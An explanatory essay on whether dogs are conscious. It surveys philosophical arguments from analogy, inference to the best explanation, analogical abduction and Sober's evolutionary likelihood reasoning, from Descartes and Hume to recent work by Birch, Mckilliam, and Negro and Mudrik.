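# Are Dogs Conscious? Inferring Animal Experience from Behaviour When Brains Differ

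## The question and the ideas it needs

A dog treads on a thorn. It yelps, limps across the garden and lies down to lick its paw, and its owner concludes that the paw hurts. The study of animal consciousness is about whether dogs and other animals have experiences, and what could justify conclusions like the owner's. For much of the twentieth century, scientists who studied animal behaviour tended to avoid the subject. It has come back since about 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, and philosophers, neuroscientists, psychologists and animal welfare scientists now work on it together, though they disagree a good deal about method. The answer matters for how people treat animals. It also matters for medicine, because studying pain in rats in order to treat it in people seems to require that the rats feel some version of it.

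The owner could defend the conclusion by pointing to the dog's behaviour and ancestry. The dog cries out, keeps its weight off the injured leg and attends to the wound, much as a person would. Dogs and humans are also both mammals, with common ancestors that already had brains and nerves, so it would be odd if they had evolved unrelated mechanisms for crying out when injured.

Both supports rest on an assumption that owners seldom put into words. When a person treads on a thorn, something happens between the injury and the cry, and it is accompanied by pain. An owner who sees a dog tread on a thorn and hears it yelp assumes that something similar happens in the dog. Sceptics question this assumption, though most do not claim that animals lack consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They argue that similar behaviour, even in closely related species, does not guarantee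 similar mechanisms, and that people underestimate how much of their own behaviour is produced by unconscious processes. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, for example, holds that much of the "fear response" in humans and other mammals comes from a defensive circuit separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience.

### Two dogs

One way to find out how much the assumption matters is to see what we can conclude without it. In *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, the philosopher Andy Mckilliam asks what people should make of systems that behave just like conscious creatures but work by profoundly different mechanisms, a question that also arises for dogs.

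The actual dog is a mammal whose brain has much in common with a human brain. The imagined dog yelps, limps and licks its paw in exactly the same way, and nobody could tell the two apart on a walk. But the process that goes with pain in people is missing from the imagined dog, and some deeply different mechanism produces the behaviour instead. Nobody has found such a dog. It is worth imagining because in the actual dog the two supports come together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Ancestry helps the owner's case because relatives tend to inherit the same machinery, and in the imagined dog that expectation has turned out false, whatever its pedigree. Only the behaviour is left. If the owner may still conclude that the paw hurts, then behaviour was enough all along. If not, behaviour counted only as a sign of a shared process, and the case for the actual dog depends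 partly on what is inside its head. (How different a mechanism has to be before it counts as deeply different is itself a matter of dispute.)

Philosophers describe the difference between the two dogs using the terms role and realizer. A state's role is what it does, meaning its usual causes and effects, and its realizer is the physical mechanism that does it. Mckilliam uses the example of a pacemaker. When the heart's natural pacemaker fails, an artificial one can keep the heart beating, so one role has two realizers, and only the role matters to the patient. But someone who had studied only artificial pacemakers could infer very little about natural ones. Pain also has a role. Bodily damage normally causes it, and it normally causes groaning, limping and a wish to be rid of it. Pain has a felt quality too, which is that it hurts. Something plays the role of pain in both dogs, and the puzzle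 is whether the hurting comes with the role or only with certain realizers.

Biologists distinguish two kinds of similarity between species, homology and convergence. A dog's foreleg and a human arm are homologous because both species inherited the same basic arrangement of bones from a common ancestor. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, but their ancestors evolved that shape separately, which is convergence. Homologous parts often work in similar ways, although an inherited part can take on a new function. There is less reason to expect convergent parts to work the same way internally. So it matters whether a dog's yelp and a human cry come from the same inherited mechanisms or only sound alike.

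### What "conscious" means

The debate over whether dogs are conscious is about phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences at all. If a creature is phenomenally conscious, there is something it is like to be that creature, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in a 1974 essay about bats. A dog is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for it to sniff a lamppost, but not if the scent only steers its nose and legs and nothing else about the dog involves experience either. Hardly anyone disputes that dogs are conscious in the everyday senses of being awake and of noticing things, such as a squirrel. In this report, "consciousness" on its own means phenomenal consciousness.

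Access consciousness, a term introduced by the philosopher Ned Block, is a different idea. Information is access-conscious when a creature can use it to reason and to control its actions, whether or not the creature feels anything. Suppose a dog watches a biscuit roll behind the sofa, finds a chair blocking the near end and goes round by the far end. The dog can use the biscuit's location to choose its route, and it doesn't need to be able to talk about that location. This doesn't settle whether the dog experiences the biscuit, but it may be evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with fever and influenza. A patient can have either without the other, but a doctor who finds a fever still has some reason to suspect influenza.

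Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of the thorn or the pleasure of a scratch behind the ears, though some writers use the word for phenomenal consciousness in general. In principle, a creature could be conscious without being sentient if it saw colours and heard sounds but neither liked nor disliked any of them. The owner who says that the paw hurts is crediting the dog with sentience, and therefore with consciousness.

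Whether a dog is conscious is a separate question from what its experience is like. Humans may never grasp what a lamppost smells like to a dog, just as Nagel thought they could not grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. But Nagel took it for granted that there is something it is like to be a bat, and not knowing what a dog's experience is like is no reason to doubt that it has any. A sceptic who argues from the privacy of experience that nobody can tell whether dogs are conscious must also make the large assumption that consciousness does nothing to explain any behaviour except talk.

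Self-awareness is a separate idea, and it comes in several kinds. A very basic kind is keeping track of which changes in sensation result from one's own movements, and this is probably widespread among animals. Thinking of oneself as a character in a continuing story may be uniquely human. A dog could feel pain in its paw without thinking of itself as the paw's owner.

All of this raises what philosophers call the problem of other minds. Each person knows only their own experiences at first hand, so what justifies believing that other people have them? John Stuart Mill answered that each of us reasons from our own case, and other philosophers have given different answers. In practice people do not doubt that others have experiences, and they have good grounds. Other people describe their experiences at length, their faces and movements mostly fit what they tell us, and the simplest explanation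 is that they have experiences broadly like ours. Someone can doubt this as a matter of philosophy but will still treat a friend's headache as real. Dogs cannot describe their experiences, so we have only their faces and movements to go on, and people can seriously doubt that animals have experiences, especially animals further from us than dogs.

### Dogs in the history of the question

The belief that many animals have experiences is very widespread across the world's cultures, and Hindu, Buddhist and Jain traditions stress the continuity between human and animal minds. The best-known doubter of animal minds is the French philosopher René Descartes. In a February 1649 letter in his *Correspondence*, he told the English philosopher Henry More that no childhood prejudice is more familiar than the belief that animals think. He thought people hold this belief because they see that animals have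 organs that look and move like their own. Since people also believe that a single soul both moves the human body and does its thinking, they suppose that animals have such a soul too.

Descartes answered that human movements have two sources, the mechanical workings of the organs and the thinking mind. In a convulsion, the body moves mechanically in spite of the mind, often more vigorously than when the will moves it. He argued that the mechanical source alone could produce everything animals do, including the cunning of dogs and foxes. He added that people already build automata that move without thought, so nature could surely produce better ones. This comes close to treating the actual dog as the imagined one, which makes the familiar movements without the part of the process that involves thought in us.

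His main reason was that animals lack language. Dogs and horses clearly show anger, fear and hunger, but he held that no animal had ever used a sound or gesture to convey anything beyond a natural impulse, whereas all humans do, even those who cannot speak aloud. He thought nobody could prove whether or not animals think, since the human mind "doesn't reach into their hearts". He told More that he denied animals thought but not sensation, so far as sensation depends on a part of the body.

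It is therefore unclear whether Descartes held the view people usually blame him for. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, begins with a dog whimpering over a broken paw and says even a philosopher would find it hard to believe the dog was not in pain. He then separates seven claims that commentators had confused. Descartes did hold that animals are machines and automata, and that they lack thought, language and self-consciousness. But Cottingham finds no evidence that Descartes thought they had no feelings at all, and some evidence that he thought they had some. In another letter, Descartes described the tricks of trained dogs as expressions of fear, hope or joy. Cottingham thinks Descartes was muddled about whether animals have any consciousness. Descartes divided the world into thinking minds and extended matter, and joy in a creature without a mind fits neither category.

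The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche defended the Cartesian position against those who held that beasts feel and think. According to the *Notes on Hume’s Treatise*, he took the apparent intelligence of animals as evidence only of the intelligence of God, who designed them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume dismissed this sort of view. In *Of the reason of animals*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he calls it an evident truth that beasts have thought and reason. He argued that because animals outwardly act as we do, we judge that their internal processes resemble ours, and then that those processes have similar causes. In his example, a dog infers from its master's tone of voice that the master is angry and that punishment is coming. If the master changes the signal that comes before a beating, the dog soon changes its conclusion. Hume thought that the dog forms these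 expectations by habit, and that people mostly do the same.

Hume also had an argument from anatomy. In *Of the pride and humility of animals*, later in the *Treatise*, he observed that where animals' parts have the same structure as ours and work in the same way, they cannot work from different causes. Anatomists already reasoned this way about the circulation of the blood, and Hume proposed to apply the same reasoning to the mind. A dog that has forgotten where it hid a bone will think of the bone when someone brings it to the place, because in dogs, as in people, one idea calls up another that was next to it. In *Of the Reason of Animals*, a chapter of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he added that an analogy has force in proportion to the resemblance behind it. These arguments all support the same conclusion about the actual dog, but not about the imagined dog, because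 its outward resemblance is complete and its inward resemblance is gone.

Charles Darwin attributed the resemblance to shared ancestry. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is one of degree, and he used dogs for many of his examples. He credited them with jealousy, shame and even a sense of humour. As evidence of humour, he described dogs that carry off a stick, squat down in front of it and dash away with it just as their master arrives. Much of his evidence came from correspondents' anecdotes. His protégé George Romanes continued the project after Darwin died in 1882. By then the weakness of the method was becoming clear, because an anecdote usually records the clever act but not how the animal came to perform it.

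The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, who opened the garden gate by putting his head under the latch, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched the habit begin, and he described it in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. Tony used to run along the low wall beside the gate, poking his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to put it under the latch. He then took nearly three weeks, and about a dozen outings, to learn to go straight to the right gap. A visitor who saw only the finished habit might well have concluded that Tony understood latches, but Morgan thought the dog never had the faintest notion why looking out at that spot led to a walk.

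The story illustrates what psychologists now call Morgan's canon, the rule that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if one lower in the scale of mental evolution can fairly explain it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, suggests that it may be the most misrepresented statement in comparative psychology. The rule is milder than it sounds, because Morgan allowed explanations by higher processes wherever there was independent evidence that the animal had them. The lower process he found in Tony was learning from "sense-experience", so he was hardly denying that dogs experience anything. He also warned against picturing a dog as a human being with the top faculties removed, or with every faculty shrunk in proportion, since a dog might surpass us in one faculty and fall short in others. The American behaviourists of the next generation, John B. Watson and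 later B. F. Skinner, went further and refused to explain behaviour by mental states of any kind. Consciousness remained a marginal topic in the science of animal behaviour until the zoologist Donald Griffin began to argue for its return in the 1970s.

Morgan also came close to the problem of the imagined dog. He held that psychologists know other minds by a double process, in which they study their own minds by introspection and use what they learn to interpret the behaviour they observe in others. To show the risk, he imagined an intelligent chronometer that studies other timepieces. If it can see only their dials, it will suppose that they all run on a mainspring and a balance-wheel, as it does, and it will be wrong about some of them. Morgan then let it open the cases. When it finds works like its own but simpler, it infers a simpler mind of the same general sort, but when it finds weights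 and a pendulum in a kitchen clock, it declines to give an opinion.

Morgan compared vertebrates, including dogs, to simpler chronometers and insects to kitchen clocks. The imagined dog would be a kitchen clock in a chronometer's case. He considered the reply that animals living in the same world must develop similar minds to cope with it, but gave it little weight. Insects live in the same world as we do, yet their bodies are not much like ours.

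## From a dog's behaviour to a dog's experience

John Stuart Mill's answer to the problem of other minds also applies to a limping dog. In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), Mill gave two reasons for believing that other people have feelings. They have bodies like his, and he knew from his own case that feelings depend on having such a body. They also act as he did when feelings made him act. He described a chain in which something happens to the body, a feeling follows, and the feeling leads to outward behaviour. He was aware of all three links in himself but could observe only the first and last in other people, so he inferred the feeling.

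The owner can argue in the same way:

1. When I tread on something sharp it hurts, and the pain makes me cry out and limp.
2. The dog has a body like mine, with skin, nerves and a brain.
3. The dog has trodden on something sharp, and it is yelping and limping.
4. So the dog is probably in pain.

This is an argument from analogy, which means inferring that another creature has experiences because it resembles me in ways that go with experience in my own case. Mill's mention of bodies matters because we cannot tell the actual dog from the imagined one by their acts alone. Whether the imagined dog has "a body like mine" depends on how far below the skin the likeness has to go, which Mill's two reasons leave open.

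Bertrand Russell's version, which Mckilliam quotes from a 1948 book, relies only on behaviour. Russell observed that whenever his own body acted in a certain way, a thought or feeling was the cause. When he saw another body act in the same way, he inferred the same kind of cause, and the more its behaviour resembled his, the more he took its mind to resemble his. By that measure, the case for experience is equally strong for both dogs. But Russell also had to believe that only a feeling could cause such an act, and he based this belief on observing himself. Observing one person is weak evidence for it, since the same act can have other causes, as when a numb leg makes someone limp.

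A common objection to all such arguments is that they generalise from one case. The philosopher Michael Tye, quoted by Mckilliam, complained in 2017 that my evidence comes only from myself, so I cannot tell which similarities to others are relevant. Mckilliam replies that any sensible explanation of consciousness would leave out some of his features, such as being 183 centimetres tall or living in Melbourne when he wrote. Other features are harder to dismiss, such as the owner's ability to talk, because one case cannot show whether it matters that the dog lacks it.

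Sometimes, though, one case is enough to generalise from. Negro and Mudrik, in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, discuss a reply that uses eggs as an example. Someone who drops a hen's egg and sees it break need not drop a gull's egg and an ostrich's egg to know that they would break too, because an egg is fragile because of what it is made of, and eggs are made of much the same thing. The reply works if consciousness is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in nature however people classify things. Most consciousness researchers assume that it is, according to Negro and Mudrik. But "consciousness" might turn out to be a loose name for several separate abilities, and then finding some of them in a dog would not be a reason to expect the rest.

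### Pain as the best explanation

Tye preferred a different argument. He imagined finding a cyclist on the road with a bleeding arm and a bent front wheel, groaning and asking for aspirin. The hypothesis that the cyclist is in pain explains all this better than any other, so Tye thought he was justified in accepting it. This is an inference to the best explanation, the same kind of reasoning that leads someone who wakes to a wet street to conclude that it rained in the night. For the dog, it goes like this:

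1. The dog is yelping, limping and licking its paw.
2. If the dog were in pain, that would explain what it is doing.
3. No other hypothesis explains it as well.
4. So the dog is probably in pain.

At least on the surface, the argument no longer relies on the owner's own pains, so it avoids the worry about generalising from one case. Most of the difficulty is now in the claim that no other hypothesis explains the dog's behaviour equally well.

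In 2024 the philosopher Jonathan Birch published a dialogue between himself and his inner critic about inferring a dog's experience from its behaviour. He begins with other people, who constantly tell him how they feel, and considers three explanations. They might be faking it, they might be using words like "tired" for internal computations that feel like nothing to them, or they might have experiences much like his. The first two put a "weird gulf" between him and everybody else, for which he has no evidence, so he accepts the third. He reasons in the same way about children too young to talk, and then about a dog chasing a ball. He argues that a feeling of excitement explains the dog's behaviour very well, and that an unconscious stand-in for excitement explains it much less well because it brings the gulf back.

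A sceptic could doubt this with some reason, because a difference in consciousness would be less strange between species than between people. Two people are built alike, so nothing would explain why one had experiences and the other had none. The imagined dog works by a different mechanism, which could explain such a difference. People also do many things without awareness, so it is not far-fetched that an unconscious process drives the dog's chase.

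Birch's critic argues instead that science has stricter standards of inference than everyday life. Someone who sees oddly shaped footprints in the snow may infer a walker with oddly shaped shoes, but physicists may not posit a new particle just to explain one strange track in a cloud chamber. The critic appeals to a rule of the nineteenth-century scientist John Herschel, that an explanation must cite a *vera causa*, or true cause. Scientists must have shown independently that the cause exists and can produce the effect. Darwin followed the rule when he used the breeding of domestic animals and plants to show that selection could produce large changes, before he used selection to explain the diversity of nature.

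The critic argues that nobody has shown that conscious states exist and cause behaviour. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett doubt that they exist. Epiphenomenalists such as T. H. Huxley doubt that they cause anything, and compare experience to the steam that trails behind a train without affecting the engine. Other theorists accept that experiences cause people to report them, but think they cause little or no other behaviour. That view would especially weaken the owner's inference from the dog's behaviour to its experience, since a dog makes no reports.

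Birch replies from his own experience. He went back to the Musée d'Orsay in Paris because he had enjoyed an earlier visit, and he refuses to believe that an unconscious process running alongside the enjoyment made the decision. The critic answers that psychologists stopped relying on introspection for good reasons. He proposes that neuroscientists first find the mechanisms that lead people to report experiences, then ask only whether animals have versions of those mechanisms, and never whether a dog has experiences. Birch says that he might once have agreed, but he now thinks that a total ban on first-person evidence throws away something valuable, and the two agree to differ. He adds that even such a sceptic can still believe, in everyday life, that a pet is conscious.

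If Birch is right, the owner may count the dog's pain as a real cause only because the owner has felt pain and noticed what it does. So the argument still depends on the owner's own case, which had seemed no longer necessary.

### Does the feeling explain the limp?

Mckilliam thinks that people who argue in this way tend not to distinguish the role of pain from the fact that it hurts. Tye sometimes explains behaviour by the hurting, as when he writes that people try to get rid of pain "because of how it feels". But he also considers the possibility that other people have only "ersatz pain", a state that does everything pain does without hurting. He rejects this possibility because he thinks it explains the facts less well than the hypothesis that they feel pain just as he does. A cyclist with ersatz pain would groan just as loudly, and a dog would limp just as badly, so, as Mckilliam points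 out, the hurting is not needed to explain behaviour in this case.

Mckilliam imagines an intelligent being with no experiences studying the limping dog. To explain the limp, it might posit a state that registers damage, a memory of the thorn and a plan to keep weight off the paw. That explanation would be complete, so the being would have no reason to add that any of these states feels like something. People do have a reason, because they know from their own experience that states like these hurt. Mckilliam concludes that the feeling usually "comes along for the explanatory ride", meaning that people attribute it along with the states that explain the behaviour.

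Mckilliam compares this to picking a chilli from a bush, finding it hot and expecting the other chillies to be hot too. The heat of the chillies does not explain why they grow on one bush in the way that rain explains a wet street. The expectation is reasonable because growing on the same plant in the same conditions would give the chillies similar amounts of capsaicin, the chemical that makes them hot. If someone had grafted a different variety onto one side of the bush, this reason would not apply to the chillies on that side. Mckilliam calls this kind of inference an analogical abduction. Like an analogy, it projects a property from one case to another, on the grounds that a shared underlying process best explains why the cases are alike. He suspects that Mill and Russell had something like this in mind.

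He allows one possible exception. A being without experiences might posit them to explain why people say puzzled things about consciousness, such as wondering whether other people see colours the other way round, but dogs don't say such things. His claim is about our grounds for believing in someone else's feelings, and it doesn't imply that feelings have no effects. If pain is a state of the brain, it has whatever effects that state has, and Birch's enjoyment may well have taken him back to the museum.

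The owner's inference therefore has two steps. The first goes from the limp to a state that plays the role of pain. Herschel's rule causes no special trouble here, because scientists can study such states in the usual ways. The second goes from that state to the experience of hurting, and the owner can take it only if the dog's state comes from the same sort of process as the owner's does. The actual dog probably meets that condition, but the imagined dog, like the grafted side of the bush, does not.

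### Two tests for the inference

Negro and Mudrik ask what any argument of this kind would have to achieve. They treat it as extrapolation, which means reasoning from a familiar domain to a less familiar one. They want to extend what we know about consciousness in typical adult humans to animals, infants and other creatures whose consciousness people dispute. They use two tests from the philosophy of science, which Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks introduced in a 1996 book about animal experiments.

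One test is whether an argument avoids the extrapolator's circle. It has to support a conclusion about the less familiar case from partial knowledge of that case, without assuming the conclusion. The other is whether it solves the problem of difference. The two cases will differ in some relevant ways, and the argument has to show why the conclusion holds anyway. Negro and Mudrik illustrate the second test with a nutrition programme that supplied food and taught mothers about diet. It succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh, where families divided responsibility for feeding children differently.

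They argue that inference to the best explanation fails the first test. If asked why pain, and not some unconscious process, best explains the limp, the owner can answer that pain explains limping in people, and might even have a well-tested theory of why. But that theory comes from studying people. Applying it to the dog assumes that limping and pain are connected in dogs as they are in people, which is what is in question. The owner could defend the assumption by pointing out how much dogs resemble people, but that would be an argument from analogy.

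The argument from analogy avoids the circularity, because the owner infers pain from the dog's resemblance to people instead of assuming it from the start. But dogs also differ from people in walking on four legs, not talking and having different brains, and the resemblances alone cannot show which of these differences matter. The egg reply would help if consciousness were a natural kind, but someone would have to show that the link between limping and pain in people is more than a coincidence. The obvious way is to argue that a single link shared by both species is a simpler hypothesis than two separate ones, as the philosopher Elliott Sober does for species with a common ancestor. However, simplicity is a reason for preferring one explanation to another, so each argument has to draw on the other.

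Negro and Mudrik therefore combine them. They use the name analogical abduction too, though they are more willing than Mckilliam to let experience do some of the explaining. Applied to a dog, their argument has six premises:

1. We have data about the observable properties of humans.
2. We have data about the observable properties of the dog.
3. The two sets of data are similar in relevant ways.
4. We have good models that explain how such properties are linked to experience in humans.
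5. If the dog has experiences, that would link its observable properties to experience in a similar way.
6. This hypothesis is better than any other.
7. So the dog probably has experiences.

The data in the first two premises are easy to collect. People who step on thorns cry out, limp, nurse the foot and say that it hurts. The dog does all of this except say that it hurts. "Observable properties" covers anatomy and brain activity as well as behaviour, so a vet could add a lot about the nerves in the paw.

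The third premise, that the similarities are relevant, looks strong for a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that high-pitched cries, fear, nursing an injury and learning to avoid its cause are all part of a common mammalian heritage. But to call these similarities relevant, we need some idea of what they are relevant to, and that has to come from the fourth premise.

The argument is weakest here, because researchers do not agree on a model of human consciousness. Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once. They would look for abilities in the dog that require such broadcasting, such as holding information in mind and combining it over time. Recurrent processing theorists hold that consciousness consists in feedback loops within the sensory areas of the brain, so they would look for those loops.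 A yelp alone would satisfy neither group. Negro and Mudrik do not insist on a complete theory. They would accept a more modest model if it explained how experience helps people perform certain tasks, but not a bare correlation between limping and pain.

Explanation also plays a different role in the two theories. If consciousness causes certain abilities, then the dog's abilities are evidence of consciousness in the way that a wet street is evidence of rain. On the recurrent processing theory, consciousness consists in feedback loops rather than causing them. Negro and Mudrik compare inferring consciousness from these loops to inferring from freezing weather that a car won't start. The cold would be the best explanation of the car's failure if it happened, not the other way round.

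The fifth premise lets the argument avoid the extrapolator's circle. The similarities give the owner a reason to propose, rather than assume, that the human model applies to the dog, and the owner then has to compare this proposal with others. The model also helps with the problem of difference. If it specifies how the important properties fit together in people, and the dog's fit together in the same way, then the dog's four legs and tail don't count against applying the model to it.

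The sixth premise requires the hypothesis that the paw hurts to be better than its rivals, including the hypothesis that a defensive circuit produces the yelp and the limp without feeling. For the actual dog, the owner can argue that it is simpler to suppose one kind of process in two related mammals than two kinds. This argument fails for the imagined dog, because anyone who knows about its mechanism already knows that there are two kinds.

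### How strong the conclusion is

Negro and Mudrik think this is the best form of argument available, but they call its results weak, meaning that it only identifies a hypothesis as worth testing. A strong abduction would justify accepting the hypothesis as true. At present, then, the owner's argument supports testing the hypothesis that the dog is conscious, but does not establish it.

One reason Negro and Mudrik give is that no agreed theory supplies the fourth premise. Another is that similarity comes in degrees, and nobody has said how much is enough. Some researchers suggest looking for a cluster of similar properties, but they would still have to decide how large the cluster must be. The owner also can't use the same evidence twice. She has already used the yelp, the limp and the licking to arrive at the hypothesis, and needs something further to accept it. Negro and Mudrik see some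 hope in going back and forth between humans and other creatures, refining the list of relevant properties each time, but they are unsure whether this would produce strong inferences or only less weak ones. In the meantime, they think weak conclusions can still guide policy.

This verdict weakens the case for dogs in particular less than it may seem to. Negro and Mudrik count human infants among the doubtful cases, so by the same standard a crying baby's pain is also no more than a promising hypothesis. The largest gap in the argument is in what scientists know about people, so it would be just as large if the animal were a crab. The similarities in the third premise, however, are far greater for a dog.

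### Searle's dog and Carruthers's theory

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle was completely convinced that his dog saw things, felt pain and got thirsty. He thought this conviction rested on the dog's behaviour together with the causes of that behaviour, rather than on an inference from behaviour alone, as the standard account holds. He could see that these were the dog's ears and this was its skin, and that the dog reacted appropriately if someone shouted in its ears or pinched its skin. He needed no neuroscience for this, only what he called "folk" anatomy and the principle that similar causes have similar effects.

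Like Mill, Searle appealed to both bodies and behaviour, but he held that behaviour counts only because of what produces it. He argued for this with a story in which engineers build conscious factory robots, discover that they are miserable, and replace them with robots that do exactly the same work using hardware known not to produce consciousness. Searle found nothing incoherent in the story and concluded that the same behaviour can occur with or without experience. The replacement robots resemble the imagined dog, with the large difference that the engineers know which hardware produces consciousness, while nobody knows whether the imagined dog's mechanism does.

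Searle's later essay *Animal Minds* (2002) begins by stating that "Many species of animals have consciousness, intentionality, and thought processes." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article of the same name dates the essay to 1994 and raises two objections to its argument. The first is that people readily believe that birds can hear, though most cannot see anything like ears on a bird, so visible organs cannot be the whole source of such beliefs. The second concerns how similar two causes must be. Suppose that an electrochemical process produces mental states in people, and that dogs have a similar but not identical one. Behaviour cannot settle whether the two are similar enough, because on Searle's view behaviour counts as evidence only once we know that the causes are relevantly alike. The article concludes that we could find out only by swapping brains with the animal.

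Searle suggested a way to handle doubtful cases. Scientists might find a feature of the nervous system whose removal makes people unconscious and whose return makes them conscious again. If monkeys and dogs had it and amoebae lacked it, scientists could then look for it in snakes and mites. He expected the real neurophysiology to be messier. This plan might settle the question for snakes, but it helps less with dogs, because Searle used his confidence about dogs to check that scientists had found the right feature. His folk anatomy has a similar limit, because the imagined dog also has ears and skin, and its owner would see the same reaction to a pinch that Searle saw.

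Searle would probably have been unmoved, since he denied that he was defending a hypothesis. He wrote that outside philosophy, the question of whether his dog or his department chairman was conscious did not arise. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers held in 1989 that his arguments against consciousness in animals, including dogs, were strong enough to oblige people to eradicate or ignore their sympathy for animals. He later argued that phenomenal consciousness requires representing one's own mental states in a particular way. On such a theory, a dog might have a state that makes it yelp and limp, but the state would not hurt unless the dog could also represent it in the right way.

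Common sense can be wrong, and Searle's confidence is not much of an argument against a well-supported theory. But Carruthers was extrapolating too. The evidence for theories like his comes mainly from people, so using one to rule out pain in a dog assumes that experience depends on the same thing in dogs as in people. This is the extrapolator's circle again, with a negative conclusion. Mckilliam notes that by 2019 Carruthers was questioning whether consciousness is a natural phenomenon, with a real division between creatures that have it and creatures that don't. If there is no such division, the owner cannot reason about pain as one reasons about eggs, but nobody can use a theory to place dogs among the creatures without consciousness either.

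## What shared ancestry adds

The owner's last argument for the actual dog was that it is simpler to suppose one kind of process in two related mammals than two. But people like simple theories partly because they are easy to understand, and that is no reason to think them true. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) looked to evolutionary biology for a better reason to accept the simpler hypothesis.

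Sober argues that one mind can be evidence about another if the two are connected, even though each of us has only our own mind to generalise from. If the contents of two urns of coloured balls are unconnected, someone could draw a thousand balls from the first and learn nothing about the second. But if both urns were filled from the same barrel, even one green ball from the first is some evidence about the second. A dog and its owner are like the urns filled from the same barrel because they share a common ancestor, so the owner's mind is some evidence about the dog's.

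He asks only whether the owner's knowledge of her own case adds anything to what the dog's behaviour already shows, not whether the dog is in pain.

### Counting changes

Suppose the behaviour is crying out and nursing an injured leg. In the owner, it comes from a process that goes with pain, and Sober would label that process M. Another process, A, could produce the same behaviour without pain. The owner wants to know whether the dog has M or A.

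The family tree is shaped like a Y. At the foot of the stem is a remote ancestor that did not behave in this way, and so had neither process. The fork is the last common ancestor of humans and dogs, and the two arms lead to the owner and the dog. If both have M, one evolutionary change is enough, because M could have appeared once on the stem and been inherited along both arms. If the owner has M and the dog has A, there must have been at least two changes, because M and A each had to evolve.

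Biologists call the preference for fewer evolutionary changes cladistic parsimony. Sober (2026) explains in *Ockham's Razor* that they use it to infer that living birds inherited their wings from one winged ancestor, since otherwise wings must have evolved many times. Negro and Mudrik apply the same principle to consciousness. The primatologist Frans de Waal had already used it to defend crediting other species with mental states like ours. Lloyd Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis about animals was that they are just like us, and he meant his canon as a check on that hypothesis.

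The count favours M only if humans and dogs inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some ants capture and exploit other ants, but nobody should infer that they have a human slaver's motives, because the two practices evolved separately. Similarly, if the species on the branches between humans and dogs did not nurse their injuries, nursing would have evolved twice, and the count would be two changes whether the dog had M or A.

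The comparison also depends on what the remote ancestor was like. If it already nursed its injuries using A, the two hypotheses tie, because M has to appear once either way, on the stem if dogs share it and on the human arm if they don't.

### From counting to probability

Counting changes does not account for how long ago two lineages split, or explain why fewer changes should be evidence of truth. Sober answers that parsimony matters here only to the extent that it reflects likelihood. In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable our observations would be if it were true, which is different from the probability that it is true. A rigged lottery would make a particular person's win very likely, but a win is poor evidence that someone rigged the lottery.

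Sober needs three assumptions. A descendant must be more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it. No change may be certain or impossible. And the two lineages must evolve independently once they have split. It follows that

Pr(humans have M, given that dogs have M) > Pr(humans have M, given that dogs have A).

The owner knows that humans have M. Humans are more likely to have M if dogs have M than if dogs have A, so this is evidence that dogs have M.

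Suppose, for illustration, that the common ancestor was equally likely to have had M or A, and that each lineage had a 90 per cent chance of ending up with its ancestor's process. If dogs have M, the chance that humans have M is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If dogs have A, the chance that humans have M is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The fact that the owner has M therefore favours M over A in dogs by about 4.5 to 1.

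Evidence of that strength does not by itself make M probable. Someone who first gave M a 10 per cent chance would raise it to about 34 per cent and still think A more probable. De Waal claimed that the more parsimonious hypothesis is also the more probable one. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, calls this dubious and defends only the modest claim that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability of its presence in chimpanzees, and the same is true of dogs.

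The argument does have one advantage over the owner's earlier ones, because it works even if feelings have no effects, as Huxley thought. Pain would then be a by-product of whatever physical state causes the limp, and a dog that inherited the state would inherit the by-product too.

### How long ago the lineages split

Humans and dogs are both placental mammals, and their last common ancestor probably lived about 90 million years ago. *The Interrelationships of Placental Mammals and the Limits of Phylogenetic Inference* gives genetic estimates of 86 to 100 million years ago for the first split among living placentals. The human and dog lineages parted somewhat after that, but before primates separated from rodents and rabbits, which *Comparative genomics reveals putative evidence for high-elevation adaptation in the American pika* dates to about 88 million years ago. These dates are not settled.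 *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates in the immediate aftermath of the Cretaceous–Palaeogene*, an analysis of fossils, dates the origin of placentals to only 65.5 to 69.5 million years ago, which would make humans and dogs more closely related. The last common ancestor of humans and birds lived much earlier, roughly 320 million years ago.

In the invented example, a lineage has a 90 per cent chance of matching its ancestor after 90 million years. If it changes back and forth at a steady rate, that chance falls to about 73 per cent after 320 million years. The 82 and 18 per cent for dogs then become about 60 and 40 per cent for birds, so the owner's own case favours M in a bird by only 1.5 to 1.

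The steady rate of change is also an assumption. Sober gives each branch of the tree a number that measures how well the state at one end predicts the state at the other, and multiplies the numbers along the path between two species. Longer paths usually give smaller products, but if one lineage changed unusually fast, a close relative could be a worse guide than a distant one. Dogs have changed quickly in some respects since people began to keep them.

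### Inherited reflexes and late feelings

Animals inherit unconscious processes as well as conscious ones. A person's hand jerks back from a hot pan before the burn hurts, and humans and other mammals share the defensive circuit that LeDoux describes. A dog's yelp could be homologous with a human cry, coming from the same inherited process, even if that process involves no feeling. Sober points out more generally that evidence for a common cause does not establish what kind of cause it is.

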